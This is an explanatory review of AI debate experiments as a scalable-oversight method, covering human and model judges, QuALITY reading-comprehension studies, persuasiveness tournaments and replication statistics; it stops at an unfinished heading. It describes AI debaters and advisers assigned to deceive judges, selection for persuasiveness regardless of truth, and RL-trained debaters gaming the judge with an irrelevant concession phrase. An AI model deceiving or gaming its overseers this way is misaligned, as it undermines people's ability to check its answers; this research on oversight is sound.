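# AI Debate Experiments: Which Findings Replicated and Which Did Not Generalize

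## How debate experiments work and what counts as a failure to replicate

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers mostly test the method on questions with known answers so they can measure judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge answers correctly. Debate raised judge accuracy by more than 25 percentage points in some experiments, but made no difference or lowered it in others.

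Debate is meant to address a weakness in how companies train current models. Much of that training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs. Raters who can't tell a true answer from a false but plausible one will reward both, so the model learns to give answers that sound right. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise models when people can't reliably judge their answers.

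### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described debate as a game. Two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides who said the most true and useful things. One agent's win is the other's loss. Copies of the same system would play each other many times and learn from the verdicts.

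Their running example is a choice of holiday destination. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of passports, but can weigh each point once someone raises it. No one has to lay out the full case for each destination, because each debater has a motive to raise the objection that hurts the opponent most.

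Debate can save the judge a lot of work, for example in counting prime numbers. Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, which the judge could never check directly, and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and so on, until the two disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty splits. In complexity theory, a judge with modest computing power can settle any question in the very large class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. By checking a single agent's answer, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, which most theorists believe is a much smaller class.

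The guarantee applies only to perfect play, which can take a lot of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) noted that the original theory let the honest debater run exponentially long computations, which no real system could finish. They designed new rules under which honesty needs far less computation. With real judges, debate depends on an assumption stated by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They called this an empirical question to be tested in each setting, and listed reasons the assumption might fail. For example, a judge may already hold a false belief that no argument will change.

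Their own test used images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, and on 74.4% without that rule. The rule therefore accounted for about half of the gain over random pixels.

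In the original proposal, debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Most later experiments have assigned the sides instead, so one debater always has to defend a false answer. Most have also used models prompted to debate, without the training that the theory assumes.

### One question, three protocols

Many of the early language experiments took their questions from *QuALITY*, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the question writers had read the whole passage. People working under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions. In the debate version, the debaters read the passage and the judge does not.

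*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes one such debate in full. It is about a story in which a boy named Eddie goes looking for uranium, and the question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers say that she is Eddie's friend and neighbour and that she goes on a hike with him. The correct answer says they prospect, find no radioactivity and have lunch, while the other says Eddie spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

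Two copies of a language model each took a side and wrote three rounds of short arguments. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked the ones that matched. In the first round, the debater with the correct answer quoted a line about the pair having "hiked and searched most of the forenoon". Its opponent quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive inside a uranium pile. Both quotations were in the story. In the second round, the first debater pointed out that Eddie gives this explanation later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. The opponent quoted more of Eddie's explanation, and by the third round claimed only that Teena goes on learning throughout the story. The human judge noticed that the explanation came at dinner and chose the correct answer with 85% confidence.

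In consultancy, the usual comparison condition, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions. An adviser assigned the isotope answer can quote the same lecture, and the software will confirm the quotation, but no opponent will bring up the dinner. The judge could ask where the conversation took place, but would first have to suspect something. Khan and colleagues remark that a lone adviser could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer.

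They also printed a consultancy that failed in this way. The question was why nobody in a small town knows a man called Haron Gorka. He is a visitor from another star, and the story contains a line about centuries of travel from a home near Canopus. The adviser, assigned to argue that he was using a false name, never quoted that line. The judge asked sensible questions, including one that raised the possibility of an interstellar visitor, but still chose the wrong answer, with 55% confidence.

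The remaining condition is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the two answers. On the question about Teena, the judge can do little better than guess. Some studies also test a judge who reads the story, to set an upper limit on accuracy.

### What each comparison measures

Comparing debate with direct answering measures whether the debate helps the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that a model judge may have seen a question during training, and a human judge may already know the answer. Without the direct-answering baseline, correct answers in these cases would be wrongly attributed to debate.

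Setting debate against consultancy measures what the opponent adds. Here the way researchers assign the adviser's answer matters a great deal. In the standard version the adviser defends the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. Take a judge who goes along with the adviser on a fraction *t* of questions, whether the adviser is right or wrong. When the adviser is right, the judge scores *t*; when the adviser is wrong, 1 − *t*. The average is

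½*t* + ½(1 − *t*) = ½

whatever the value of *t*. A trusting judge and a wary one both end up at 50%, unless they can tell good advice from bad. So consultancy can drag a judge down. Someone who would score 70% alone might score 55% after listening to such an adviser and 65% after a debate. Debate would then have beaten consultancy by ten points, and the judge would have done better to listen to nobody.

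*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the baseline. The researchers deliberately used an even split to create a worst-case version of training on human feedback, with an adviser who may be actively misleading, and to start the judge at even odds, as in a debate. That is a reasonable case to study, but it does not represent a typical AI assistant, which usually argues for the answer it would have given anyway. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested advisers who could choose their side. On text questions with no hidden article, these advisers chose the correct answer 84% of the time, so a judge who always believed them would have scored 84%.

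Kenton and colleagues concluded that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and that strong evidence for debate would have to include a clear win over direct answering. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, warn that forced advocacy can leave consultancy "artificially weak". *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes three of the main studies as showing that debate has an advantage over consultancy when the adviser has the wrong answer half the time.

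### Hidden text and capability gaps

Any experiment on weak supervision needs debaters who are in some sense stronger than the judge. In 2018 few AI systems outperformed people at anything involving language, so Irving and colleagues proposed showing the debaters information the judge cannot see, as a substitute for greater reasoning ability. The QuALITY debates use this design, known as the hidden-text setting. The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot, though the judge may be just as capable.

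In experiments with a capability gap, everyone sees the same material and the debaters are the stronger models. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. Their judges were people without expertise in the topic and a range of models that score lower on standard benchmarks. This setup is closer to the situation that worries researchers, but it is harder to control. Benchmark rankings give only a rough measure of how much stronger one model is than another, and a judge who can see the whole problem can ignore the debate and solve it alone.

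The setting also changes which baseline is hard to beat. When the text is hidden, a judge answering directly, without a debate, is close to guessing, so almost any way of getting sentences from the story to the judge will help. Beating direct answering in this setting may show only that debaters can pass on quotations. In a capability-gap setting, nothing is hidden and direct answering already reflects everything the judge can do unaided, so any improvement has to come from the arguments.

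### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across studies, because judges start from different places. One common remedy is to ask how much of the available room a protocol fills:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − direct answering) / (fully informed judge − direct answering)

In the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, model judges scored 48% alone, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% when they could read the story. Debate recovered about 62% of the gap between judging alone and judging with the story (27.6 of 44.5 points). Consultancy, at 54%, recovered about 13%.

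The measure depends on the accuracy figures used as its endpoints. Human judges in the same study went from 60% alone to 88% with debate, but nobody measured their accuracy with access to the story. If it matched an earlier figure of 89% for human readers on hard QuALITY questions, debate would have recovered 97% of the gap. However, Khan and colleagues had kept only questions that every unhurried reader got right, and expected the true ceiling to be higher. With a ceiling of 100%, the same judgments would give a share of 70%. In a capability gap, the judge already sees everything, so the formula has no natural upper endpoint.

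### Four kinds of failure

People say that a finding "did not replicate" about several different situations, and they call for different conclusions.

In the strict sense, a finding fails to replicate when a repeat of the same design, with the same questions, models and rules, gives a different result. This counts against the original finding, which may have been due to luck or error. Clean examples are rare because a second team almost always changes something. Kenton and colleagues, for example, drew on the same pool of 400 QuALITY questions as the earlier study and adapted its prompts, but they used different debaters and a different method of selecting persuasive arguments.

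A finding can also hold on its original task but fail on new ones. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat direct answering when the judge could not see the source article, but results were mixed on mathematics, logic and other questions where nothing was hidden. These results support the reading-comprehension finding but not a general claim about debate.

Some experiments keep the same task but change the participants. Michael and colleagues found an advantage for debate over consultancy when skilled people debated, but no difference when GPT-4 replaced them. The judge can matter as much as the debater. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved on people's prior beliefs but did not give weaker model judges comparable help in most settings.

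Finally, a result may depend on a detail of the protocol, as the digit experiment's result depended on making the liar commit in advance. Such a finding can be repeatable as long as experimenters keep the rule, but it may disappear if someone drops the rule, thinking the simplification harmless.

Studies that disagree tend to differ in several ways at once. Elasky and colleagues decline to fully reconcile the earlier positive and null results because the studies used different protocols, tasks and judges. It is impossible to tell from the disagreement alone which of these differences mattered.

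### Why a small null result proves little

An effect that seems to disappear in a replication may still be real, because a small study can easily miss it. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task. If a judge's true accuracy is 70%, the measured score on 128 questions will fall within about 8 points of that in 95% of studies. The margin is about 11 points for the difference between two protocols, each tested on its own sample of that size. If debate really added 5 points, the difference would reach statistical significance in roughly one such study in seven. Detecting it in four studies out of five would take about 1,250 questions per protocol. Giving the judge the same questions under both protocols usually reduces both the margin and the number of questions needed, but seldom by enough to make a very small study reliable.

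On their one task with images, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and direct answering (p = 0.11). If the two protocols were equally good, there would still be a gap at least this large in about 11% of studies, but the result does not show that they are equally good. For the same reason, a significant gain in one study and a non-significant gain in the next need not conflict. For example, gains of 10 and 4 points, each with a margin of error of 8 points, are both compatible with a true gain of 7.

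A null result is informative when the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and, for the two pairs of models where debate did not help, included a power calculation, which estimates the size of effect their data could have detected. But they tested only five pairs of models, which they say is too few to establish a rule about which pairs benefit from debate.

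## Human debates at New York University: two null results, then a positive one

In 2022 and 2023, a research group at New York University ran three debate experiments on QuALITY questions, with people as both debaters and judges. In the first two, judges who read opposing arguments did no better than judges who read none. In the third, judges were right ten percentage points more often after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. This positive result is statistically fragile, and the group changed so many things before the third experiment that nobody can tell which of them mattered.

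### One argument for each answer

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork for the first experiment, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). A writer read a whole story, argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, and picked out one to three snippets as evidence. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong. The two arguments on a question were independent, so neither responded to the other. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) explains that the group used human writers because language models still handled long texts poorly.

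The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked, then had 90 seconds with the story. Depending on the condition, they got the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with both the snippets and the arguments.

The snippets improved judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and unhurried readers in earlier tests. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets added, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

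The judges may hardly have read the arguments. Half of them finished within 54 seconds when they had only snippets, and within 57 seconds when they also had arguments. Two full-length arguments total roughly 170 words, which most people would need more than half a minute to read, so judges must have skimmed them or spent less time on the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through, mostly because they didn't trust them. These 21 were about as accurate as the workers who used the arguments. More time did not seem to help, since pilot judges performed almost the same with 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

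Bowman, the group's senior researcher, took the result as "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, and said it would be significant news if they could not. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments, also guessed that the debates were too shallow, but she had seen another problem when people debated a short story. When the question is whether a text implies something, debaters often can't say what in the wording convinced them, so they have little to show a judge.

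### Adding a rebuttal

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues kept the group's existing arguments and paid professional writers to rebut them. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its master, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that only bounty hunters would insist on unharmed captives. In rebuttal, a writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted a line in which the ship's masters wish to "question and examine" the passengers.

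This time the researchers chose their judges more carefully, hiring 32 freelancers, running a pilot and keeping the more accurate half. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment, with the story available throughout. They gave one answer after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets but no arguments.

Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant "abstain". Under the first payment scheme, abstaining paid best for a judge who was less than 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so a second scheme raised the threshold to 75%.

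Under the first scheme, judges answered correctly on the first judgment 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.8% with them. They answered wrongly 17.1% and 20.4% of the time, and abstained on the rest. The rebuttals made no difference, with 74.8% and 72.2% correct on the second judgment. When the researchers encouraged abstention, judges answered correctly on the first judgment 63.3% of the time without arguments and 60.6% with them. But of the questions they chose to answer, they got 82% right in both conditions.

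Parrish and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between conditions by more than chance would explain. The factors were the presence of arguments, whether the judgment was the first or second, and the payment scheme. With abstentions left out, none had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination.

Poor writing by the debaters probably doesn't explain the null result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average for each type was above 7 out of 10. About nine in ten rebuttals of wrong arguments addressed the argument they were supposed to answer. But the published statistics correspond to only 13 judges, too few to rule out a benefit of a few points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that debate "is not a helpful format" for reading comprehension, which is a stronger claim than a test with so few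 judges, all with the story in front of them, can support. Bowman summarized the result more narrowly, saying that the group remained optimistic about debate, but not on this task with so little time and discussion.

### Taking the story away

In the third experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge, who could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, so one round could reveal at most about 1.8% of an average story. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, had to state a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue the debate.

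Judges competed on a leaderboard. Their score was

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who gives the right answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −0.25. Giving it 10% scores −3.42, and stopping at once with 50% scores −1. The formula rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

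The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve belonged to the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. They learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to review debates that had gone wrong.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The experiment did not separately test judges answering without help, but they began 91% of debates with probabilities between 45% and 55%, so they would have been close to guessing.

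Consultancy failed mainly when the adviser was lying. Dishonest advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time. They could not have raised this to 50%, the error rate of a judge who guesses, by refusing to answer. As Michael pointed out when a reader raised this, judges knew which answer the adviser was defending, so silence would have revealed the lie.

Under the experiment's scoring rule, judges averaged −1.24 in consultancy and −0.89 in debate. A judge who declared 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored higher than the consultancy average.

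### Why the judges got it wrong

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often several per session. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies.

In 11 of the 24 debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In nine, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In six, the judge stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. In two more, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so neither debater could challenge the new reasoning.

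In consultancy, by contrast, the most common problem was that the judge never got the decisive evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 13 of the 25 failures. Some judges got it through persistent questioning, but they had to guess what to ask for.

The researchers concluded from this contrast that debate should improve as AI systems become more capable, while consultancy should get worse. They reasoned that better debaters would miss less evidence and better-trained judges would stop too early less often, whereas a more skilful dishonest adviser would hide evidence more successfully. But a better debater is also a better liar when assigned the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this, and added that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked. Counts of 11 and 13 sessions are suggestive, but too small to establish how the balance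 shifts with skill.

### GPT-4 takes over the debating

The same experiment included a first test of the hopeful view, in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters and advisers while the judges remained human. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy.

GPT-4 debated badly. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for humans. Judges rated its engagement with its opponent 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for humans.

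GPT-4 was also a poor liar, which made consultancy easier for the judge. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 advised dishonestly but only 74% of the time when it was honest, because its lies were clumsy enough to spot and its honest advice could be too unconvincing to settle their doubts. Michael and colleagues suggested that training GPT-4 to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at deception, and that better prompts might have made it more skilled.

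"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" presents its results as a trend. As debaters improve from GPT-4 to skilled humans, accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. This fits the theory, but the data are limited. With GPT-4, the difference between debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so a real advantage of several points could have been missed. The data also don't show that the effect of debate depended on who was debating, since comparing the ten-point gain with humans to the two-point loss with GPT-4 gives a p-value of about 0.13.

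### What changed between the experiments

| | Single turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Human debates, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes per judgment | Quotations only |
| Length | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Up to the judge; 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's role | Reads | Reads | Reads and asks questions |
| People arguing | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced competitive debaters |
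| People judging | 194 crowd workers | Freelancers selected for accuracy | The same 19 people who debated |
| Comparison condition | Story and snippets without arguments; story alone | Story and snippets without arguments | One adviser, assigned the wrong answer half the time |

Michael and colleagues offered three explanations for the different outcomes. First, judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so give the debaters little attention. The reading times from the first experiment support this. Second, judges who can ask questions can get the information they need. Third, debaters who know that another round may follow have a reason to avoid claims they can't defend.

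The last of these has the weakest support. Adding a rebuttal did nothing in the second experiment, and debates in the third lasted less than one round longer on average. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a later study with AI debaters and an AI judge, found the same accuracy after one turn as after two, and the judge seemed insensitive to refutations in the second speech. But neither comparison tests the idea directly, because the debaters in both knew exactly when the exchange would end. The six debates that judges got wrong by stopping after one round also suggest that further rounds can matter to a human judge.

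The researchers' list does not include the participants' skill, even though they had replaced freelancers and crowd workers with competitive debaters who received months of feedback. Their comparison with GPT-4 gives some reason to think skill was important.

The comparison condition also changed, which changed the question. In 2022 the researchers asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations, while in 2023 they asked whether adding an opponent makes an untrustworthy adviser safer. Both answers can be correct, because a judge might gain nothing from arguments when the story is at hand but still do much better with two debaters than with one possible liar when it isn't. Even consultancy would count as a success in 2023 by the 2022 standard, which was whether judges do better with arguments than without them, because it raised judges' accuracy from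 near chance to 74%.

The third experiment also lacked the most revealing control from the first, a condition with quotations and no arguments. Human advisers quoted more per round than debaters did, so debate did not win simply by showing the judge more of the text. But debaters quote for both sides, and a judge given only those two sets of quotations might have done nearly as well.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time, for example by letting judges of the skilled debaters skim the story, or by hiding the story but allowing only one round. The group did not run those experiments. Comparing absolute scores doesn't separate the explanations either, because the researchers also selected their questions somewhat differently in 2023.

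### The argument over p = 0.04

The positive result drew criticism as soon as it appeared. On 17 November 2023, habryka (2023), in *Debate helps supervise human experts [Paper]*, shared the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. One commenter called it a negative result in disguise, noting that the paper had four conditions but reported a significant difference in accuracy between only one pair, at p = 0.04. The commenter had not checked whether the researchers had corrected for multiple tests, and suspected that academic incentives had pushed them towards a positive headline.

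Another reader answered the charge of spin by pointing out that some of the same researchers had stated in the titles of both 2022 papers that debate did not help.

The statistical complaint was more serious. Four conditions make six pairs, and testing more pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so for six tests, p would have to be below about 0.008.

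Michael replied that the team had not corrected for multiple comparisons because human debate against human consultancy was the main comparison, and they had expected a clear difference there from the beginning. Researchers who name a single comparison in advance don't need to correct for others they might have made. The paper's timeline only partly supports this defence. Human debates began in February 2023, but the team did not develop the consultancy condition until June. They had no consultancy results to influence that choice, but they had already been collecting debates for four months.

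Even treated as a single planned test, the result is fragile. The error analysis implies that judges were right in 130 of the 154 debates and 71 of the 96 consultancies. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised p to about 0.06. The 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from roughly zero to 21 percentage points. Michael and colleagues checked whether differences between judges could explain the gap, and it remained just significant (p = 0.0487).

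That check can't remove the effect of practice. When the group began its regular feedback sessions, participants were already experienced at judging human debates but were still learning how to question an adviser, so some of the ten points may reflect their greater experience with debate.

Michael said he would have liked more data, but that each human debate took around two hours of people's time in total, plus the work of training and supervising them. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, described the project as an intensive effort lasting many months. If debate's true advantage is ten points, a study of this size would find a significant difference a little less than half the time. Finding it four times out of five would take about 250 sessions in each condition, twice as many as the group managed with human debaters.

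Michael also argued that the experiment understated what debate can do, because the debaters' only advantage was having read a story that takes about half an hour to read, and because a persistent judge could get a lot out of a lone adviser. Another researcher added that he and Michael had judged 36 of the human debates without a mistake, and thought more careful judging could bring overall accuracy to at least 90%. The other judges were right in 94 of the remaining 118 debates, or 80%. The two perfect records show how well debate can work for judges who helped design the experiment, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work for judges a company might hire.

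Checking whether debate beats consultancy again with new judges and debaters is a better test than reanalysing the same 250 sessions, which won't settle the matter. Debate did win again in 2024, when Khan and colleagues used the hidden-text design with stronger AI debaters. That year, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael still considered the human result evidence for using debate on hard tasks once models argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from only one domain.

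## The 2024 result that more persuasive debaters help judges, and attempts to repeat it

Michael and colleagues predicted that debate would work better as debaters improved, but they could compare only two levels of skill, GPT-4 and practised humans. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 AI debaters of varying skill. AI judges were right more often when the debaters were more persuasive, and less often when the advisers in consultancy were more persuasive. An outsider later reran part of the experiment and again found a large gain from debate. Nobody appears to have rerun the test of persuasiveness, and a similar study from 2023 found no strong trend.

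### How the debates worked

In each of the three rounds the debaters wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's latest argument until the next round. They were instructed to open with the background a judge would need, attack the opponent's case in the second round and answer criticism in the third. They could plan in a private scratchpad. Each argument was limited to 150 words, which capped a debate at 900. An adviser in consultancy got 300 words a round, so that any advantage for debate could not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

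To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a debater writes N versions of an argument and another model selects the most convincing one. In the main experiments N was 16 and the selector was GPT-4 Turbo, which had no access to the story. Each draft was paired with a placeholder in which the opponent merely asserted that its own answer was best, and the draft's score was the probability the selector gave to its answer. In a debate about a narrator's opinion of a man named Gorb, a draft that scored 99.98% went to the judge instead of one that scored 95.4%. The selector had no information about which answer was correct, so the procedure favours convincing arguments whether or not they are true.

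### Accuracy with model and human judges

With GPT-4 Turbo in every role, the judge was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% when answering directly. Human judges scored 88%, 78% and 60%. The researchers compared people and models on the same 47 questions, so the models' 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. They then ran the model judges on 400 questions, and debate again beat consultancy with every judge model.

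The researchers chose 21 paid workers from 30 recruits as the human judges, selecting people who tended to agree with the others and explained their answers well. They avoided selecting on accuracy on the hard questions, because they wanted a method that would work where nobody has the correct answers. The judges made 953 judgments and got no feedback. In some sessions they could question the debaters between rounds, and in others they read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.001), and questioning the debaters made no difference to accuracy. The 60% figure for direct answering comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions.

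Michael and colleagues had found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 did the arguing. Best-of-16 selection can't fully explain why Khan and colleagues got a different result. They ran seven smaller experiments before the main trial, and the first used GPT-4 without selection. Judges who read finished debates scored between 86% and 92% in every experiment with GPT-4 models, and debate beat consultancy each time the researchers compared them. The two teams also used different prompts, judges and questions, any of which could have mattered.

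The researchers read every transcript that had led a human judge to the wrong answer. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Michael and colleagues had seen the same pattern with human debaters and based their prediction about better debaters on it.

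### How they measured persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness without an answer key, by how often the judge picks its answer, averaged over debates in which it defends each side. They built 20 debaters from four language models, varying the number of drafts and sometimes adding a critic that suggests improvements. In a tournament on 291 questions, each debater played four opponents of similar strength, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

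From the results they calculated Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

The researchers set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft at zero. GPT-4 Turbo with best-of-16 had an average rating of 141 across three model judges, which means it should beat Claude about 69% of the time.

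They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. In these debates the two sides are equally skilled, so judge accuracy is how often the copy arguing for the correct answer wins. Accuracy rose with the debater's rating.

More persuasive debaters do not necessarily make judges more accurate. A debater can have different ratings for defending correct answers and wrong ones, and only the gap between them affects accuracy. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. If extra drafts had raised both ratings equally, judges would have been no more accurate. In the tournament, the more persuasive debaters had a larger gap, so they had improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones.

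In consultancy, by contrast, advisers won more often as the number of drafts grew, but judges became less accurate because dishonest advisers gained more than honest ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at deception.

Some of this decline follows from arithmetic. Suppose judges agree with an adviser 80% of the time, averaged equally over correct and wrong answers. Even if they always believe the honest adviser, they must believe the dishonest one 60% of the time, so their accuracy can't exceed 70%. Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater can only win if the other loses. The contrast between the rising and falling lines therefore reflects both how the two protocols work and how the models behave.

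Persuasion is also hard to separate from general ability. A debater's language model predicted its rating better than the number of drafts did, and GPT-4 Turbo was both the most persuasive debater and among the most reliable at quoting the story. The best evidence that persuasion itself matters comes from comparisons within a single model. For GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1, selecting from more drafts raised both win rates and judge accuracy, although GPT-4 Turbo's gain in persuasiveness levelled off after 16 drafts.

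### Does the trend hold for human judges?

The tournament used only model judges, and there is much less evidence from human judges. In one further experiment with 32 questions, people judged two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with best-of-16. The judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which is consistent with the trend.

But human judges were about equally accurate with both weak debaters, even though the model judges had rated Claude 139 points higher, more than twice the gap between Claude and the best-of-16 GPT-4 Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that different things persuade people and models. Accuracy in the GPT-4 experiments ranged from 86% to 92%, and was 88% with the most heavily optimised debaters. These experiments used different questions, so they can't rule out a modest trend, but they suggest that selecting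 from more drafts made little difference to human judges when GPT-4 was debating.

### When a different model selects the arguments

In the main tournament, GPT-4 Turbo both selected the arguments and judged the debates, so the arguments could have been tailored to this particular model. The researchers tested this by having GPT-4 Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, select the arguments while GPT-4 Turbo still judged. Accuracy fell, and the link between debater skill and accuracy weakened.

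Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences, and recommend matching the selector to the judge. They argue that the main finding still holds because Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which were not used to select arguments, also judged more accurately when the debaters had higher ratings.

That is a reasonable defence, but the test leaves two explanations open. GPT-4 Base strongly favoured answers in a particular position, so it may have been a poor selector that added noise. The researchers also reused the ratings from the original tournament instead of measuring how persuasive the newly selected arguments were. A better test would use a competent selector whose preferences differ from the judge's. The question matters for human oversight because people can't read 16 drafts of every argument, so a model will usually have to select for them.

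### An earlier test at Anthropic

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, looked for the same trend on QuALITY, also with a judge who could not see the passage. This work addressed nearly the same question as the 2024 paper but came out before it, so it was not a replication attempt.

Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models did not engage with their opponents over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater, a version of Claude 2, write one argument without seeing the other side's. The debaters trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The more strongly the judge favoured one argument, the larger the winner's reward and the loser's penalty. The judge, another version of Claude 2, trained at the same time on questions with known answers.

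On 500 questions not used in training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given only the question and answers stayed at about 67%, even after training. Debate added about 6 points before training and 11 after it, compared with 28 for GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 study. The gain was smaller partly because accuracy without debate was higher. The passages included magazine articles, where general knowledge can help, while Khan and colleagues used only science fiction stories.

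Training and best-of-N selection both made the debaters more persuasive, and the two effects added up. But when Radhakrishnan plotted judge accuracy against debater rating, he found no "strong effect". He thought this was probably because models at the time had limited ability, and did not take it as serious evidence against debate.

The narrower range of debaters may be another reason. All of them came from Claude 2, whereas the debaters in the 2024 tournament ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo. The judge was also weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. The single round is a less likely cause, because GPT-4 Turbo judged the 2024 debates most accurately after one or two rounds.

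Some of the persuasiveness may also have been superficial. In initial runs without judge training, debaters learned to begin their case for the wrong answer by conceding that the correct one might look right at first glance. This phrasing swayed the judge even though it had nothing to do with the passage, which shows that a debater can win more often without giving the judge better evidence. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem.

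### A rerun for $60

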